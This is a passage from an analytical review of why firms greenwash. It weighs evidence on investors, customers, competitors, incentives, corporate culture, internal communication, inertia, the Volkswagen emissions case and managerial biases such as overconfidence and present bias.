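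Some investors reward green claims, some punish them and some investigate them. The effect on a firm therefore depends on which of them own its shares, and the evidence does not support treating investor demand simply as a cause of greenwashing.

### Customers

There is much less evidence about customers, and how much firms gain by appearing green to them is uncertain. Kim and Lyon put sales of green products at more than $40 billion in 2011, far below the $230 billion that Delmas and Burbano give for 2009. The two estimates probably counted different things, since the market is unlikely to have shrunk by four-fifths in two years.

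Keresztúri and colleagues found that companies based in countries with greater environmental awareness were significantly less likely to greenwash, and that awareness mattered most in energy, utilities and materials. They think the public acts as a watchdog in these countries. The finding suggests that customers' concern for the environment doesn't encourage greenwashing, since greenwashing would then be more common where people care more.

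This is evidence against a simple version of the consumer demand hypothesis, but not strong evidence. Environmentally aware people also vote, work for companies and live near factories, and they may push firms to have fewer accidents. Many companies in these three industries also sell mainly to other businesses, so consumers may have had little effect on the result. Companies that sell directly to shoppers, such as clothing and food brands, would be a better test.

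Marquis and Toffel expected firms with more foreign customers to disclose less selectively, but the difference was tiny. A firm that made 25 percent more of its sales abroad would score about 0.005 lower on selective disclosure. The result is also weak evidence about demand for green products, because foreign customers are not necessarily greener than domestic ones.

A better study would compare firms that make similar products for different customers. If demand encourages greenwashing, and households care more about the environment than shipyards do, a paint company that sells to households should greenwash more than one that sells to shipyards. For now, consumer demand is a plausible cause of greenwashing, but there is little direct evidence for it.

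### Competitors

Delmas and Burbano cite the change in UBS's climate policy as evidence that firms copy their rivals' green claims. Something similar happened in the oil industry after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989. Exxon had to tell its shareholders about the spill, but other large oil companies also wrote more about the environment. On average, the industry's major companies doubled the space they gave the subject in their annual reports.

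The other companies may have been copying Exxon. Lyon and Maxwell think they were responding to closer scrutiny of the whole industry, but the reports alone don't show which explanation is right. Almost any study of imitation has this problem, because rivals sell to the same customers, answer to the same regulators and read the same news, so they may all start making green claims at once without copying each other.

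The usual measures of greenwashing make imitation even harder to detect. Keresztúri and colleagues measured positive communication with a rating that compares each company with its peers. They acknowledge that their test would miss exaggeration if every firm in an industry used it to improve its rating. Yu, Luu and Chen's score has a similar limitation because it always averages zero across the sample. Both measures can identify a firm that exaggerates more than its rivals, but not an industry whose firms have copied each other's exaggerations.

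Greater competition does not necessarily lead to more green claims either. Deregulation exposed American utilities to competition and made them more likely to understate their environmental achievements. Kim and Lyon attribute this to pressure from shareholders, so it does not directly test whether firms copy each other. But it does show that competition in general can have different effects from competition over green reputations. Imitation could also lead a firm to make fewer green claims, if its rivals have decided to keep quiet.

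To test imitation properly, researchers would need a case in which one company changed its claims for a reason that did not affect its rivals, such as a change of owner. If the rivals then changed their claims too, imitation would be a likely explanation. Without such evidence, competitive pressure is the least supported of the market drivers.

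## Do incentives, culture, poor internal communication and inertia lead firms to greenwash?

Rival companies often face the same regulators, campaigners and customers, yet some greenwash and others don't. Delmas and Burbano look inside the firm for the reason, drawing on research into other subjects, such as fraud and product development. Researchers have since tested some aspects of the arguments about culture and poor internal communication by studying companies' social and environmental promises. The arguments about incentives and inertia still rely mainly on analogies with other subjects.

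### Incentives

A manager whose bonus depends on a target can earn the bonus by reaching the target or by falsely claiming to have reached it. Delmas and Burbano cite research showing that rewards for reaching arbitrary financial goals often lead to unethical behaviour. One of their examples is General Electric, which defrauded the government on a missile-warhead contract in 1985, a fraud some observers blamed on the company's incentives. Delmas and Burbano infer that a quota for green publicity would tempt marketing staff to skip checks or ignore their doubts about a message.

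Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, tested the general mechanism in a laboratory. They gave 154 students seven one-minute rounds to make words from seven letters. They told one group to do their best, gave a second group a goal of nine words a round with no money attached, and offered students in a third group $2 for each round in which they reached nine. The goal was hard, since only about a tenth of the people in a pilot study had done that well.

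The students then checked their own work with Scrabble dictionaries and recorded on a separate, anonymous sheet whether they had made nine valid words. Those in the paid group took their winnings from an envelope of cash. The students did not know that a final round used different letters for each of them, which let the researchers match every answer sheet to its workbook without learning whose it was.

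| Group | Students | Valid words per round | Overstated at least once | Overstated when one word short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 5.46 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 cases (15%) |
| Goal of nine, no reward | 44 | 5.83 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 cases (34%) |
| Goal of nine, $2 a round | 53 | 6.17 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 cases (48%) |

Setting a goal more than doubled the share of students who overstated their results, even without a monetary reward. The additional effect of money was small enough to be due to chance. Some students may have miscounted, but careless students should understate their results as often as they overstate them, and the students with goals overstated significantly more.

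Students were most likely to cheat when they had just missed their goal. Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted this because a small lie is easier to justify and a near miss is harder to admit. If companies behave the same way, one that promised packaging with 50 percent recycled material and reached 48 percent would be more tempted to claim success than one that reached 20 percent.

But most students in every group were honest, and the experiment made cheating unusually safe. Schweitzer and colleagues expect goals to do less harm where other people can see the results. A factory whose emissions are measured by a regulator is closer to that situation than to the anonymous word game.

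Later experiments had different results. Welsh and Ordóñez found in 2014 that difficult goals raised effort at first, but they linked a series of such goals to exhaustion and unethical behaviour, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business's *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016). The article also describes how leaders at the US Veterans Health Administration responded to an aggressive target for waiting lists by creating a fake list that met it.

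But Keith (2018) repeated and extended an American experiment on high and rising goals and did not find the effects on unethical behaviour that she expected. She divided 101 participants among three kinds of goal and told half of them in advance how the goals would develop. Each of the six groups had only about 17 people, so her experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

None of these experiments involved environmental claims, and the analogy fits some claims better than others. Schweitzer's students reported on their own work, like a plant manager who reports whether her plant met its emissions target. A marketer with a quota of green messages doesn't need to misreport his work, because he can meet the quota by publishing messages he hasn't checked. Burbano made this point to Columbia Business School, warning that managers with such quotas may tick boxes without thinking about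 what the company is doing. The worry is reasonable, but testing it would require comparing the accuracy of claims at firms with and without quotas.

Companies can also tie pay to environmental results instead of publicity. Whether this reduces greenwashing should depend on how they measure the results. A bonus for lower measured emissions rewards a manager for cutting pollution, but if the bonus depends on a sustainability rating, she may also be able to earn it with a more flattering report.

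*Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) provides some evidence on pay from a study of how 17 multinational corporations carried out their social and environmental policies. Seven did so consistently. Of these, two made heavy use of social and environmental criteria when they appraised managers, four made some use and one made little. Of the other ten, none made heavy use, five made some and five made little.

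At a southern European energy company that the researchers call Power, most employees' salaries depended partly on social performance, and each department had its own responsibilities for sustainability. Energetic, a competitor in the same region, also set ambitious goals and linked some salaries to them, but it left most of the work to a central office and changed little in its operations. Edible, a food company, carried out its policies well even though most of its managers' bonuses did not depend on them.

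These figures suggest that firms that reward managers for responsible conduct are more likely to carry out their policies. But the evidence is partly circular, because Crilly and colleagues counted appraisal criteria as one sign that a firm was carrying out its policies. Firms that already take their policies seriously may also be more willing to pay for results.

### Ethical climate

An ethical climate is employees' shared view of which reasons should count in a decision. Delmas and Burbano use a standard classification with three types. In an egoistic climate, employees think decisions should serve self-interest. In a benevolent climate, they think decisions should serve the well-being of everyone affected. In a principled climate, they think decisions should follow rules such as the law or a professional code, whatever the consequences.

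Suppose a copywriter suspects that a detergent's label overstates how harmless it is to rivers. In an egoistic climate, her colleagues will ask whether the claim sells and whether anyone will find out. In a benevolent climate, they will think of the buyers and the rivers, and in a principled one, they will ask whether the claim meets the company's advertising code.

Earlier studies had found that unethical behaviour was more common in organizations, or parts of organizations, where egoistic climates dominated, and that written codes of conduct reduced it even there. Delmas and Burbano infer that brown firms with egoistic climates will greenwash more and that firms with codes will greenwash less. The inference is sound only for claims that somebody in the firm knows or suspects to be misleading. Even then, employees in a benevolent climate might exaggerate their company's achievements to advance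 an environmental mission they believe in.

The closest direct test is a survey of 118 firms in Germany by Blome, Foerstl and Schleper (2017), in *Antecedents of Green Supplier Championing and Greenwashing*. They asked purchasing managers about two leadership styles rather than measuring the three climates. The styles were ethical leadership, in which senior managers set an example for their staff, and obedience to authority, in which employees must follow their superiors' instructions exactly. The researchers also asked about what they call ethical incentives, meaning whether the firm rewarded ethical behaviour and punished unethical behaviour.

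All the firms had codes of conduct, and the researchers measured greenwashing by how far the manager thought the code was only window-dressing. They asked about the firm's conduct rather than the manager's own to give managers less reason to flatter themselves.

Firms that demanded obedience greenwashed more. Firms with ethical leaders greenwashed less, but the link was too weak to distinguish from chance. Ethical leaders did affect real practice, as their firms were more likely to seek out suppliers who pursued environmental goals on their own initiative.

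Obedience had a stronger link with greenwashing in firms that rewarded ethical behaviour and punished unethical behaviour. Blome and colleagues think employees in such firms aim to look compliant. For example, if a boss demands that every supplier follow the code and rewards employees for it, they can please him most quickly by collecting signed forms.

Delmas and Burbano's remedies include codes of conduct and rewards and penalties for employees, but in the German survey firms used the code itself to greenwash. The results suggest that rewards and punishments may work badly in a firm where nobody dares to tell a superior that a policy is failing. They do not show that ethical incentives are generally harmful, and Blome and colleagues found that firms with such incentives were more likely to seek out green suppliers.

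The survey has several weaknesses. One manager per firm answered every question, so a resentful manager could have rated the firm badly on both leadership and greenwashing. Window-dressing might also lead to the demand for obedience, rather than result from it, if leaders with something to hide discourage questions. All 629 managers approached came from one university's executive education database, and fewer than a fifth took part. The researchers did not ask whether the firms polluted, so the survey cannot show which were brown. Leadership and incentives together explained only about 21 percent of the variation in greenwashing.

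The survey therefore supports a link between culture and greenwashing, but not the specific claim about egoistic climates. An employee who obeys an order to exaggerate may do so to help her own career or because she believes that following instructions is her duty.

### Poor internal communication

A company can publish a false claim even if no one in it lies. Suppose a development team redesigns a bottle cap to use 30 percent less plastic and reports the result as "30 percent less plastic". The marketing department, which never sees the drawings, prints on the label that the whole bottle contains 30 percent less. A year later the company switches to a heavier cap from a cheaper supplier, but the purchasing department has no reason to tell marketing, so the label stays the same.

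Delmas and Burbano base this driver on management research, which had found that knowledge often passes poorly between departments, especially when their staff have no direct relationships. It had also found that new products do better when researchers work closely with the rest of the firm. These studies measured whether projects succeeded, not whether advertisements were true. Closer contact might even help marketing staff choose the most flattering true fact about a product, which would replace false claims with selective disclosure.

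Schweitzer's check for carelessness suggests a way to test whether poor internal communication explains greenwashing. If departments simply misunderstand each other, marketing should undersell products about as often as it oversells them. If it mostly oversells them, misunderstanding is not the whole explanation. Marketing staff may not know the facts and may also check good news less carefully than bad news, in which case better communication would fix only part of the problem.

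Kim and Lyon found that American utilities both overstated and understated their environmental performance, depending on growth and deregulation. Ordinary miscommunication would not obviously explain this pattern.

The main evidence on internal confusion comes from Crilly and colleagues, who studied why firms under similar outside pressure differ in whether they carry out their policies. They matched firms in pairs or threes by industry, size and geographic reach, so that each group contained at least one firm that carried out its policies consistently and one that did not. All the firms had taken the easy steps, such as publishing an ethical code and mentioning social benefit in their mission statements. Between 2005 and 2007 the researchers interviewed 169 executives and 190 outsiders, such as campaigners, regulators and customer groups.

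They then scored each firm on four conditions:

- **Room to hide.** They compared outsiders' ratings of the firms in an industry with those of a rating agency that had better data. Where outsiders were much more generous than the agency, firms could conceal more.
- **Agreement among outsiders.** They asked outsiders what companies in the industry were responsible for, and measured how much the answers varied.
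- **Managers' interests.** Executives divided ten points among four reasons for responsible conduct. Two concerned new business and two concerned avoiding risks and costs.
- **Agreement among managers.** They asked executives the same question about responsibility that they had asked outsiders.

Crilly and colleagues looked for combinations of conditions that accompanied kept or broken promises, instead of estimating the average effect of each condition. They found two ways that firms decouple. When outsiders know little about a firm, managers who see no advantage in carrying out a policy fake it deliberately. When outsiders want conflicting things and managers disagree about what the policy means, different parts of the firm do different things and the firm "muddles through".

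The scores for seven of the firms show how this works, and where it doesn't.

| Industry | Firm | Did managers see an opportunity? | Did managers agree? | Did the firm carry out its policies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High technology | Smart | Yes | Yes | Consistently |
| High technology | Technic | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| High technology | Silicon | Mostly | No | Little |
| Food and drink | Edible | Yes | No | Consistently |
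| Food and drink | Consumption | No | No | Little |
| Extraction | Excavation | Mostly not | Yes | Consistently |
| Extraction | Resource | Mostly not | Yes | Little |

The high-technology and food and drink industries fit the theory well. Outsiders knew the high-technology firms well but disagreed about what they should do. Managers at all three firms saw business opportunities in responsible conduct, so a lack of interest cannot easily explain why Silicon did so little. The firms differed more in how far their managers agreed with each other. In food and drink, where outsiders knew less about the firms, managers at both firms disagreed among themselves, but only Edible's saw a business opportunity.

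Excavation and Resource do not fit this explanation, because they had the same scores on all four conditions but did opposite things. The two banks in the study also fit it poorly. Outsiders knew little about them, so managers' interests should have determined what they did, but the bank that carried out its policies more consistently was the one whose managers saw less opportunity. Its managers agreed with each other more than the other bank's did. Four conditions allow 16 combinations, so a study of 17 firms has very few cases of each.

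The study is good evidence that firms can break promises through confusion, as Bowen argued they could. It doesn't show how common this is, and it covers social as well as environmental policies. It also concerns managers who disagree about what a policy requires, which is a separate problem from the one Delmas and Burbano described, where marketing staff lack facts about a product.

Whether a firm is faking or muddling affects which remedy would work. Audits should help when managers hide what they are doing, but a firm whose managers disagree first needs to decide what its policy means. An executive at Nucleus, a chemicals company that carried out its policies consistently, said that "agreeing what is important cannot be done in a decentralized way". This supports Delmas and Burbano's advice to centralize decisions about environmental communication. That advice has limits, because Energetic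 had a central office and its business departments had still changed very little.

### Inertia and aspirational talk

Organizational inertia means that a firm's structures and routines persist after its leaders decide to change them. Delmas and Burbano argue that a sincere promise can be misleading because the firm is slow to act on it. They expect inertia to be strongest in large, old firms, and the gap between promises and action to be widest during mergers and changes of chief executive.

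Under their own definition, though, a brown firm that promises to become green is greenwashing from the day it announces the promise, because it combines poor performance with positive communication. Inertia can explain only why the greenwashing lasts. It explains more under a stricter definition that counts a promise as misleading only once its deadline has passed.

Suppose two firms promise to halve their emissions in five years, but by then neither has cut them by more than a tenth. One reaches its target three years late and the other never does. Inertia plausibly explains the first firm's delay, while the second may never have meant to change. A study that ended at the five-year deadline would not distinguish the two firms.

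*Talking the talk, moral entrapment, creeping commitment* supports part of the argument. It notes that firms typically build corporate responsibility standards into their routines well after endorsing them, and may do so only in part. But it links partial adoption to a conflict between social expectations and efficiency. A firm that delays because change is expensive is choosing to delay rather than unable to move quickly. Individual managers may also put off costs, which looks the same as inertia from outside the firm.

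Some organization scholars are more hopeful. They argue that public statements of ideals a firm has not yet reached, which they call "aspirational talk", can improve its later conduct. A promise gives campaigners something to quote and gives employees who want change an argument to use in meetings. It may also attract recruits who take it seriously, and breaking it becomes more embarrassing over time.

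A promise can also replace action, because a firm has less reason to act if the promise alone satisfies investors or persuades officials to postpone a law. General Motors lobbied against its own electric vehicle goals, and the utilities on the American voluntary register reported cuts while their emissions rose. But the utilities were reporting past cuts, and a public goal with a deadline might have put more pressure on them.

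To separate these views, researchers would need to compare firms that had similar emissions before some of them promised cuts. The firms that made promises should later improve more than the others if promises influence conduct, and no more, or less, if promises are a substitute for action. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because firms that already expect to cut their emissions are more likely to promise it. The best evidence would come from a case where something outside the firms' control, such as a new listing rule, made some firms publish goals but not similar firms.

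Evidence on firm size gives little support to the inertia hypothesis. If large firms are the slowest to change, their greenwashing should respond least to a new rule, at least in the first years. But Luu and colleagues found that greenwashing fell more among large firms after the American emissions reporting programme began. Large firms may have more inertia but also more staff and money to spend on compliance. Size also cannot explain all the variation, because Crilly and colleagues compared firms of similar size and still found large differences in what they implemented.

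Some firms overcome inertia, do exactly what they promised and still pollute. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* calls this problem "means-ends decoupling", in which organizations invest heavily in a policy that fails to achieve its purpose. Athanasopoulou, Marti and colleagues, in *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling*, treat it as a possible reason companies still do so much environmental damage while committing to more and more responsibility. A brown firm that advertises such a policy is greenwashing under the 2011 definition, although neither inertia nor dishonesty is the cause.

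### The Volkswagen case

Writers on greenwashing often use Volkswagen to illustrate the effects of a bad corporate culture. The company fitted diesel cars with devices to cheat emissions tests and sold them as clean. In its sustainability report for 2014, it wrote of putting its "creative powers to good use for the benefit of people and the environment". In 2015, the year the cheating came to light, the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices, which rank companies for investors, named Volkswagen best in its class.

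The cause of the Volkswagen scandal is a matter of interpretation. Blome and colleagues report that many experts suspected the company's leadership and incentive schemes, but that the case remained unresolved for lack of informants and other sources. Burbano called for better incentives when she discussed the scandal with Columbia Business School, but this was general advice, not a finding about how Volkswagen paid its staff.

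The known facts do rule out some explanations. A misunderstanding between departments cannot produce a device designed to cheat a test, and inertia doesn't explain why a company would install one. In Crilly and colleagues' terms, the engineering was "faking it" rather than "muddling through".

The advertising is harder to classify because it depends on what the people who wrote it knew. They were lying if they knew about the devices, but they made an honest mistake if they relied on official test results, since colleagues had deceived them as well as the public. In that second case, one campaign could have combined deliberate fraud by engineers with accidental greenwashing by marketers, and the two groups would need different remedies.

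Incentives and obedience could each explain the fraud. Engineers who could not meet an emissions limit on time might have cheated to reach a target, as some of Schweitzer's students did, or because a superior told them to. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what targets the engineers had, who approved the devices and what happened to anyone who objected. It would also help to study carmakers that set equally hard targets and demanded as much obedience but did not cheat, because without that comparison it is easy to find a fault in Volkswagen's culture after the fraud and treat it as the cause.

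## Do managers' biases lead firms to greenwash?

Delmas and Burbano argue that predictable errors of judgement make managers of brown firms too willing to approve green claims. These errors include optimistic bias, narrow decision framing and hyperbolic discounting. Psychologists and economists had studied them in people starting businesses, saving money or taking risks, but none of the research that Delmas and Burbano cite on the biases concerns green claims.

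A cynical manager makes a false claim because it serves her interests, while a biased manager makes a claim she would reject if she judged the odds correctly or kept to her own plans. Pointing out the error might therefore stop the biased manager, but the cynic already knows her claim is false.

### Optimistic bias

People with an optimistic bias overestimate the chance of good outcomes and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Delmas and Burbano's main evidence is a 1988 survey of new entrepreneurs by Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg. Eighty percent put their own chance of success at 70 percent or better, and a third said they were certain to succeed. Yet on average they gave businesses like theirs only a 59 percent chance.

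These answers are hard to reconcile. Even if the remaining fifth gave themselves no chance, the entrepreneurs' average estimate of their own chances would be at least 66 percent. Their confidence was also not correlated with things that help a business succeed, such as a college education, supervisory experience and starting capital.

Optimistic bias can take the form of too high an opinion of oneself, excessive hope about future events, or an exaggerated sense of control. Each could lead a manager to make a green claim. A manager who thinks too highly of her firm may believe it is cleaner than it is. One who is too hopeful about the future may underestimate the chance that a journalist will check the claim. One who overestimates her control may expect to talk her way out of a scandal. Delmas and Burbano rely mostly on excessive hope about future events, as with the manager in the earlier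 example who estimated the odds of exposure at half their actual level.

Optimism can also lead managers to make unrealistic promises, because people often base forecasts on a plan for success instead of on how similar plans turned out. Suppose a plan to halve emissions has six independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of finishing on time. A manager who judges each step separately sees little risk of delay, but the chance that all six finish on time is only 53 percent.

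The survey is good evidence that entrepreneurs misjudge their prospects, but much weaker evidence about salaried executives, because pessimists seldom start businesses and because estimating a new business's chance of success is a different task from estimating the chance of a fine.

### Narrow decision framing

Narrow framing means deciding each matter in isolation. Delmas and Burbano give the example that people often don't cut their spending when they learn they are about to lose income. A marketing director might approve the slogan "carbon neutral by 2030" without asking what the factories would have to do by then. Or she might consider the sales a claim will bring this year but not the damage to the firm's reputation if someone disproves it.

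But narrow framing can also make people too cautious. Delmas and Burbano cite Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which argues that people turn down good gambles because they look at each one alone. Suppose a false claim would earn $2 million but carries a 5 percent chance of a $30 million loss, for an average gain of $500,000. A manager who minds losses twice as much as she enjoys gains would value it at $2 million minus 5 percent of $60 million, or −$1 million, and reject it. If she considered 20 such claims together, with independent risks, gains on some claims would offset many of the losses on others. She would then value the set at about +$1.9 million and approve it.

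Narrow framing therefore encourages greenwashing when managers overlook later costs, and discourages it when they notice the risk but not how it averages out. Delmas and Burbano discuss only the first effect.

Researchers can't easily tell from company records whether a manager overlooked a later cost or considered it and went ahead anyway. The large studies of executives' overconfidence and short-termism described below do not measure narrow framing, so they neither support nor refute this driver. Researchers could test it by comparing firms that approve a green promise and its budget at the same meeting with firms that approve them separately. If narrow framing matters, the firms that decide separately should break more promises.

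### Hyperbolic discounting

Someone who discounts hyperbolically is impatient about the present but patient about the future. She might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Economists often approximate this pattern with a formula for present bias:

Value today = payoff today + β × (δ × payoff in one year + δ² × payoff in two years + …)

Here δ is an ordinary yearly discount, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that further reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. If β is 1, the formula describes a person who discounts at a constant rate.

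Suppose a manager has a β of 0.6 and, for simplicity, a δ of 1, so she gives everything after today a weight of 0.6. A clean-up would cost 10 and return 14 a year later. If she plans it for next year, it is worth 0.6 × (14 − 10) = 2.4, so she promises it. When next year comes, the cost is immediate and the return is still a year away, so the clean-up is worth 0.6 × 14 − 10 = −1.6, and she postpones it. If she plans it for the year after that, it is worth 2.4 again, so she can renew the promise just as sincerely.

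The table compares her with two managers who discount at a constant rate.

| Manager | Value when planned for next year | Value when that year comes | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (β = 0.6, δ = 1) | 0.6 × (14 − 10) = 2.4 | 0.6 × 14 − 10 = −1.6 | Promises, then postpones |
| Constant rate, patient (β = 1, δ = 0.9) | 0.9 × (0.9 × 14 − 10) = 2.34 | 0.9 × 14 − 10 = 2.6 | Promises and cleans up |
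| Constant rate, impatient (β = 1, δ = 0.6) | 0.6 × (0.6 × 14 − 10) = −0.96 | 0.6 × 14 − 10 = −1.6 | Plans no clean-up |

If a manager discounts the future at a constant rate, the value she places on a clean-up a year in advance is the value she will place on it when the time comes, multiplied by her discount factor. The two values have the same sign, so she never reverses her decision unless the facts change. Impatience alone therefore doesn't lead her to promise a clean-up sincerely and then delay it.

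The example also assumes that the present-biased manager doesn't foresee her own delay. If she did, she might bind herself, for instance by signing a contract with a builder in advance. A public promise could also work if breaking it hurt her immediately. If she had to either clean up in the promised year or abandon the project, any immediate penalty above 1.6 would make her clean up. But if she could plan to do it the following year instead, which looks worth 2.4 to her, the penalty would have to exceed 4. A firm deadline should therefore work better than a target that managers can keep moving.

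### Overconfident chief executives

Researchers can't give thousands of chief executives (CEOs) a psychological test, so they infer overconfidence from what CEOs do. A common method uses stock options, which let a CEO buy shares in her company at a fixed price. If she can buy at $20 when the shares trade at $50, she can sell them immediately for a guaranteed profit of $30 a share. Her salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious CEO would usually take the money. If she keeps waiting, she probably expects the price to rise further. CFA Institute (2017) describes a study that used this measure and found lower corporate social responsibility (CSR) scores at companies with overconfident CEOs.

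The measure seems to capture a real difference between executives. *Government Regulation, Executive Overconfidence, and Carbon Information Disclosure* reviews research finding that overconfident executives make more mergers than others, and that their mergers earn less. But a CEO might hold on to her options because she knows of good news that investors haven't heard. And even a CEO who is too optimistic about her company's share price may accurately judge the risk of a lawsuit over a label.

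Su and Sauerwald (2019), in *CEO overconfidence and CSR decoupling*, came closer to testing Delmas and Burbano's 2011 hypothesis. They studied S&P 500 companies from 2006 to 2014 and compared how positively each company reported on its social responsibility with how it actually performed. The gap was wider at companies with overconfident CEOs, as the hypothesis implies, although the measure covers social as well as environmental matters.

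However, the gap could be wider under overconfident CEOs because their companies perform worse, not because they talk more. If two companies' reports both score 60 for optimism, but one company scores 50 for performance and the other 40, the second company's gap is twice as wide. In the study that CFA Institute describes, overconfident CEOs' companies did perform worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Does overconfident CEO lead to corporate environmental misconducts?*, also found more violations of environmental rules under overconfident CEOs at listed Chinese firms from 2004 to 2016. Overconfidence may therefore help to make firms brown, whereas the 2011 framework uses optimism only to explain why brown firms speak positively about their environmental performance.

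Other studies suggest the opposite. Das and Saha followed 1,600 listed American companies from 2010 to 2020 and found that those with optimistic CEOs, also identified by a measure based on stock options, had lower greenhouse gas emissions. Bao and Li, in *CEO Overconfidence in Real Estate Markets*, found that American property trusts with overconfident CEOs performed better on social responsibility. Optimistic CEOs may invest in clean technology because they expect it to be profitable.

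Kreinhop (2026), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Social Responsibility*, reviewed 62 studies and found positive, negative and mixed effects, which he attributes partly to differences in how researchers measured overconfidence and responsibility. Some of the measures are doubtful. INSEAD Knowledge's *The Societal Costs of CEO Overconfidence* describes research that judged CEOs' hubris from their press coverage, but reporters may call a CEO arrogant only after her plans have failed. *Managerial overconfidence, corporate social responsibility activities, and financial constraints* (2020) instead uses software to score how optimistic the language is in American companies' annual reports.

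That last method would be especially misleading in a study of greenwashing. Su and Sauerwald treat optimistic language in responsibility reports as part of the outcome to explain. If a researcher also used optimistic language to identify overconfident CEOs, companies whose writers favor such language would score high on both measures, and the measures would correlate even if no CEO was overconfident.

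### Short-sighted managers

Several Chinese studies examine "managerial myopia", a tendency to favour the short term. Researchers usually count the words about the near future in the section of the annual report where managers discuss the business, then divide by the section's total word count. If 50 of 20,000 words concern the short term, the score is 0.25 percent.

Researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology used this kind of text analysis in *Managerial myopia, technological innovation, and greenwashing* (2025), with 7,428 observations from 2012 to 2022. Firms with more short-sighted managers greenwashed more, especially if they polluted heavily or were in decline. Yu, Qiu and Qiao studied listed Chinese firms from 2011 to 2021 in *Managerial decision horizon and corporate greenwashing* (2025). They also found more greenwashing where managers had shorter horizons, and identified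 lower environmental investment as one reason.

Both results fit hyperbolic discounting, but they fit plain impatience equally well, and they also fit an unbiased manager who expects to leave soon. In the clean-up example, a manager who will retire before the 14 arrives bears the cost of 10 for no return, so she has good reason to leave the work to her successor. A firm that is short of cash may also have to put this year's bills first. Both teams found a stronger link between short-termism and greenwashing in firms that had trouble raising money.

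Greenwashing may pay for a while. Li, Zhou and Lan (2025), in *Greenwashing's Dilemma*, found that it first increased the value of listed Chinese firms, by making it easier for them to raise money, but later reduced their value. A manager who greenwashes and leaves before the value falls has made a selfish decision rather than a mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether short-termism is a trait. *Does managerial short-termism always matter in a firm's corporate social responsibility performance?* treats a person's orientation towards the present or the future as innate. In *Environmental Policy and ESG Greenwashing* (2026), researchers at Xiamen University attribute short-termism to pressure from performance targets and share prices. They studied China's 2016 soil pollution control plan, which made polluters liable for life and allowed penalties against the responsible individuals as well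 as the firm.

The Xiamen team compared firms in seven regulated industries with other listed firms from 2011 to 2021. After the plan, the regulated firms' greenwashing score fell by 0.104, about a tenth of a standard deviation, relative to the other firms' score. Short-term language in their reports also fell. This second result favours the view that managers were responding to incentives, because a new rule can't change managers' innate traits within a few years. It can, however, change which managers firms appoint and what they write.

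The researchers also conclude that the plan reduced greenwashing by making managers less short-sighted, but their method can't establish this. They first estimated how far the plan changed short-termism, then used the predicted level of short-termism to explain greenwashing. With the same control variables in both steps, the prediction is only a rescaled version of the plan variable. Anything else the plan reduced, even something unrelated to greenwashing, would appear to explain the fall in greenwashing equally well.

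Hyperbolic discounting implies a more specific prediction that none of these studies tests. Present-biased managers should sincerely schedule clean-ups and then postpone them when payment is due, even if costs and expected returns haven't changed. Researchers could test this by tracking environmental projects that firms announced with a date and a budget. If present bias causes the delays, firms that sign contracts in advance should finish more of their projects than firms that leave the final decision until payment is due. But firms that are serious about a project are also more likely to sign early, so the best evidence would come from a rule that forced some firms to sign early.

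### Does uncertain enforcement strengthen the biases?

Delmas and Burbano argue that uncertain regulation strengthens managers' biases, which is plausible in the case of optimism. A manager can more easily persuade herself that her own false claim will go unpunished when the regulator fines only a few such claims, without explaining why, than when it fines every one.

The argument is much weaker for hyperbolic discounting. The manager in the clean-up example knows every cost and return but still breaks her promise. Better information about enforcement wouldn't change her behaviour unless it also showed her an immediate penalty.

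The Harbin researchers found that "environmental uncertainty" strengthened the link between myopia and greenwashing. In management research, this phrase usually means unpredictable business conditions, such as unstable sales, not uncertainty about environmental law. When sales are unstable, a manager with sound judgement may also have good reason to focus on the short term.

The Chinese soil plan is more relevant because it made liability clearer and monitoring closer, and greenwashing fell. But it also made punishment harsher, which would deter an unbiased manager too. A better test would make the rules clearer while holding penalties constant. A clearer edition of the FTC's Green Guides, which explain which environmental claims the agency regards as misleading, could provide one. If uncertainty makes managers more optimistic, the new edition should reduce false claims most at firms with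 overconfident CEOs, provided the FTC doesn't start enforcing the law more strictly at the same time.

### Can a bias survive committees and lawyers?

A large company's green claims may pass through marketing staff, engineers, lawyers and senior executives before the company publishes them. Delmas and Burbano say little about how one person's error gets past all the others.

Whether a group decision corrects its members' optimism depends on how common the optimism is and how the group decides. Suppose five people vote on a claim that only an optimist would approve, and each forms a view independently. If each has a 30 percent chance of being too optimistic, a majority approves the claim only 16 percent of the time. If the chance is 70 percent, a majority approves it 84 percent of the time. Majority voting therefore reduces the effect of a rare bias but amplifies a common one, and psychologists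 consider optimism common. Giving each person a veto works better, because the claim then passes only 17 percent of the time even when each has a 70 percent chance of being too optimistic.

Real colleagues don't judge independently. A lawyer who depends on a confident CEO for her job may keep her doubts to herself. Employees might do the same at the firms in Blome and colleagues' survey that demanded obedience. Some evidence also suggests that CEOs have considerable personal influence. In 2022, Wernicke, Sajko and Boone attributed about 30 percent of the variation in social responsibility among firms to the CEO, though that figure includes the CEO's values and abilities as well as any biases.

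The best evidence that colleagues can restrain a biased CEO comes from studies of boards of directors. Su and Sauerwald found a weaker link between overconfidence and decoupling where outside directors had expertise in social responsibility and a financial stake in the company. Directors may need both the knowledge to spot an exaggerated report and a reason to object to it. Zhang and colleagues found that the link between overconfidence and environmental violations was weaker where the board was independent and stronger where the CEO also chaired it.

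But strong boards should restrain a dishonest CEO as well as an overconfident one. *CEO power and corporate social responsibility decoupling* reports that American firms with powerful CEOs decoupled more from 2002 to 2017, and attributes this to managers' power without mentioning bias. Evidence that boards matter therefore supports the idea that individuals influence what firms say, but it doesn't show that those individuals are making a mistake.

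### Deceit, vanity and motivated reasoning

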